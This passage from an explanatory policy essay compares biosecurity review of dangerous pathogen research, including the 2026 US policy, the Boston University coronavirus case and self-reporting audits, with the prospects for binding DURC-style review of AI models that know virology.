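Managed publication suits a study whose sensitive data interests perhaps a few hundred specialists, because reviewers can look at each application. They could not do that for everyone who wants a general-purpose model, but a developer can come closer by checking only the people who want fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does. Designs made on a computer are also cheaper to reproduce than laboratory measurements, so managed publication may not protect them for as long.

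### How well has review worked in biology?

The early lists were too narrow. The 15 agents and toxins in the 2012 policy included no coronaviruses, although SARS had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. The new policy corrects this by covering every biological agent, but critics say it is too vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter rules, thinks it could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The same report counts 40 projects paused since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond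 to outbreaks. A broad rule about AI models that know virology could similarly hinder medical research.

Compliance has depended heavily on scientists reporting their own work, even though reporting it can delay it by months. In 2022 researchers at Boston University made a hybrid coronavirus, and officials at the federal institute that had funded some of the group's work learned of it from the news. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to report it. Under the 2026 policy, the national board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that a project raises no concern. Even at that maximum, a random audit would miss about three-quarters of the mistaken or false ones. AI developers have at least as much reason to judge their own models harmless, since they can lose customers if they are delayed.

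The Boston case also shows how much the system depends on public money. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must now report annually on risky projects funded by others, but the policy only encourages institutions without such funding to follow similar procedures. The 2025 order had called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days. The 2026 policy leaves the question to a working group and acknowledges that stopping all such research would require further legislation. The law firm Jones Day (2026) repeats this point in its client summary.

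This dependence on federal funding is a bigger problem for AI, because the leading companies pay for their training runs with private money and a five-year ban on life-science grants would barely affect them. Under the policy, institutions that ignore its advice may also become less eligible for federal contracts, which some AI companies want. But a company could give up the contracts and release its model anyway, so a binding version of DURC review for AI would need a statute from the start.
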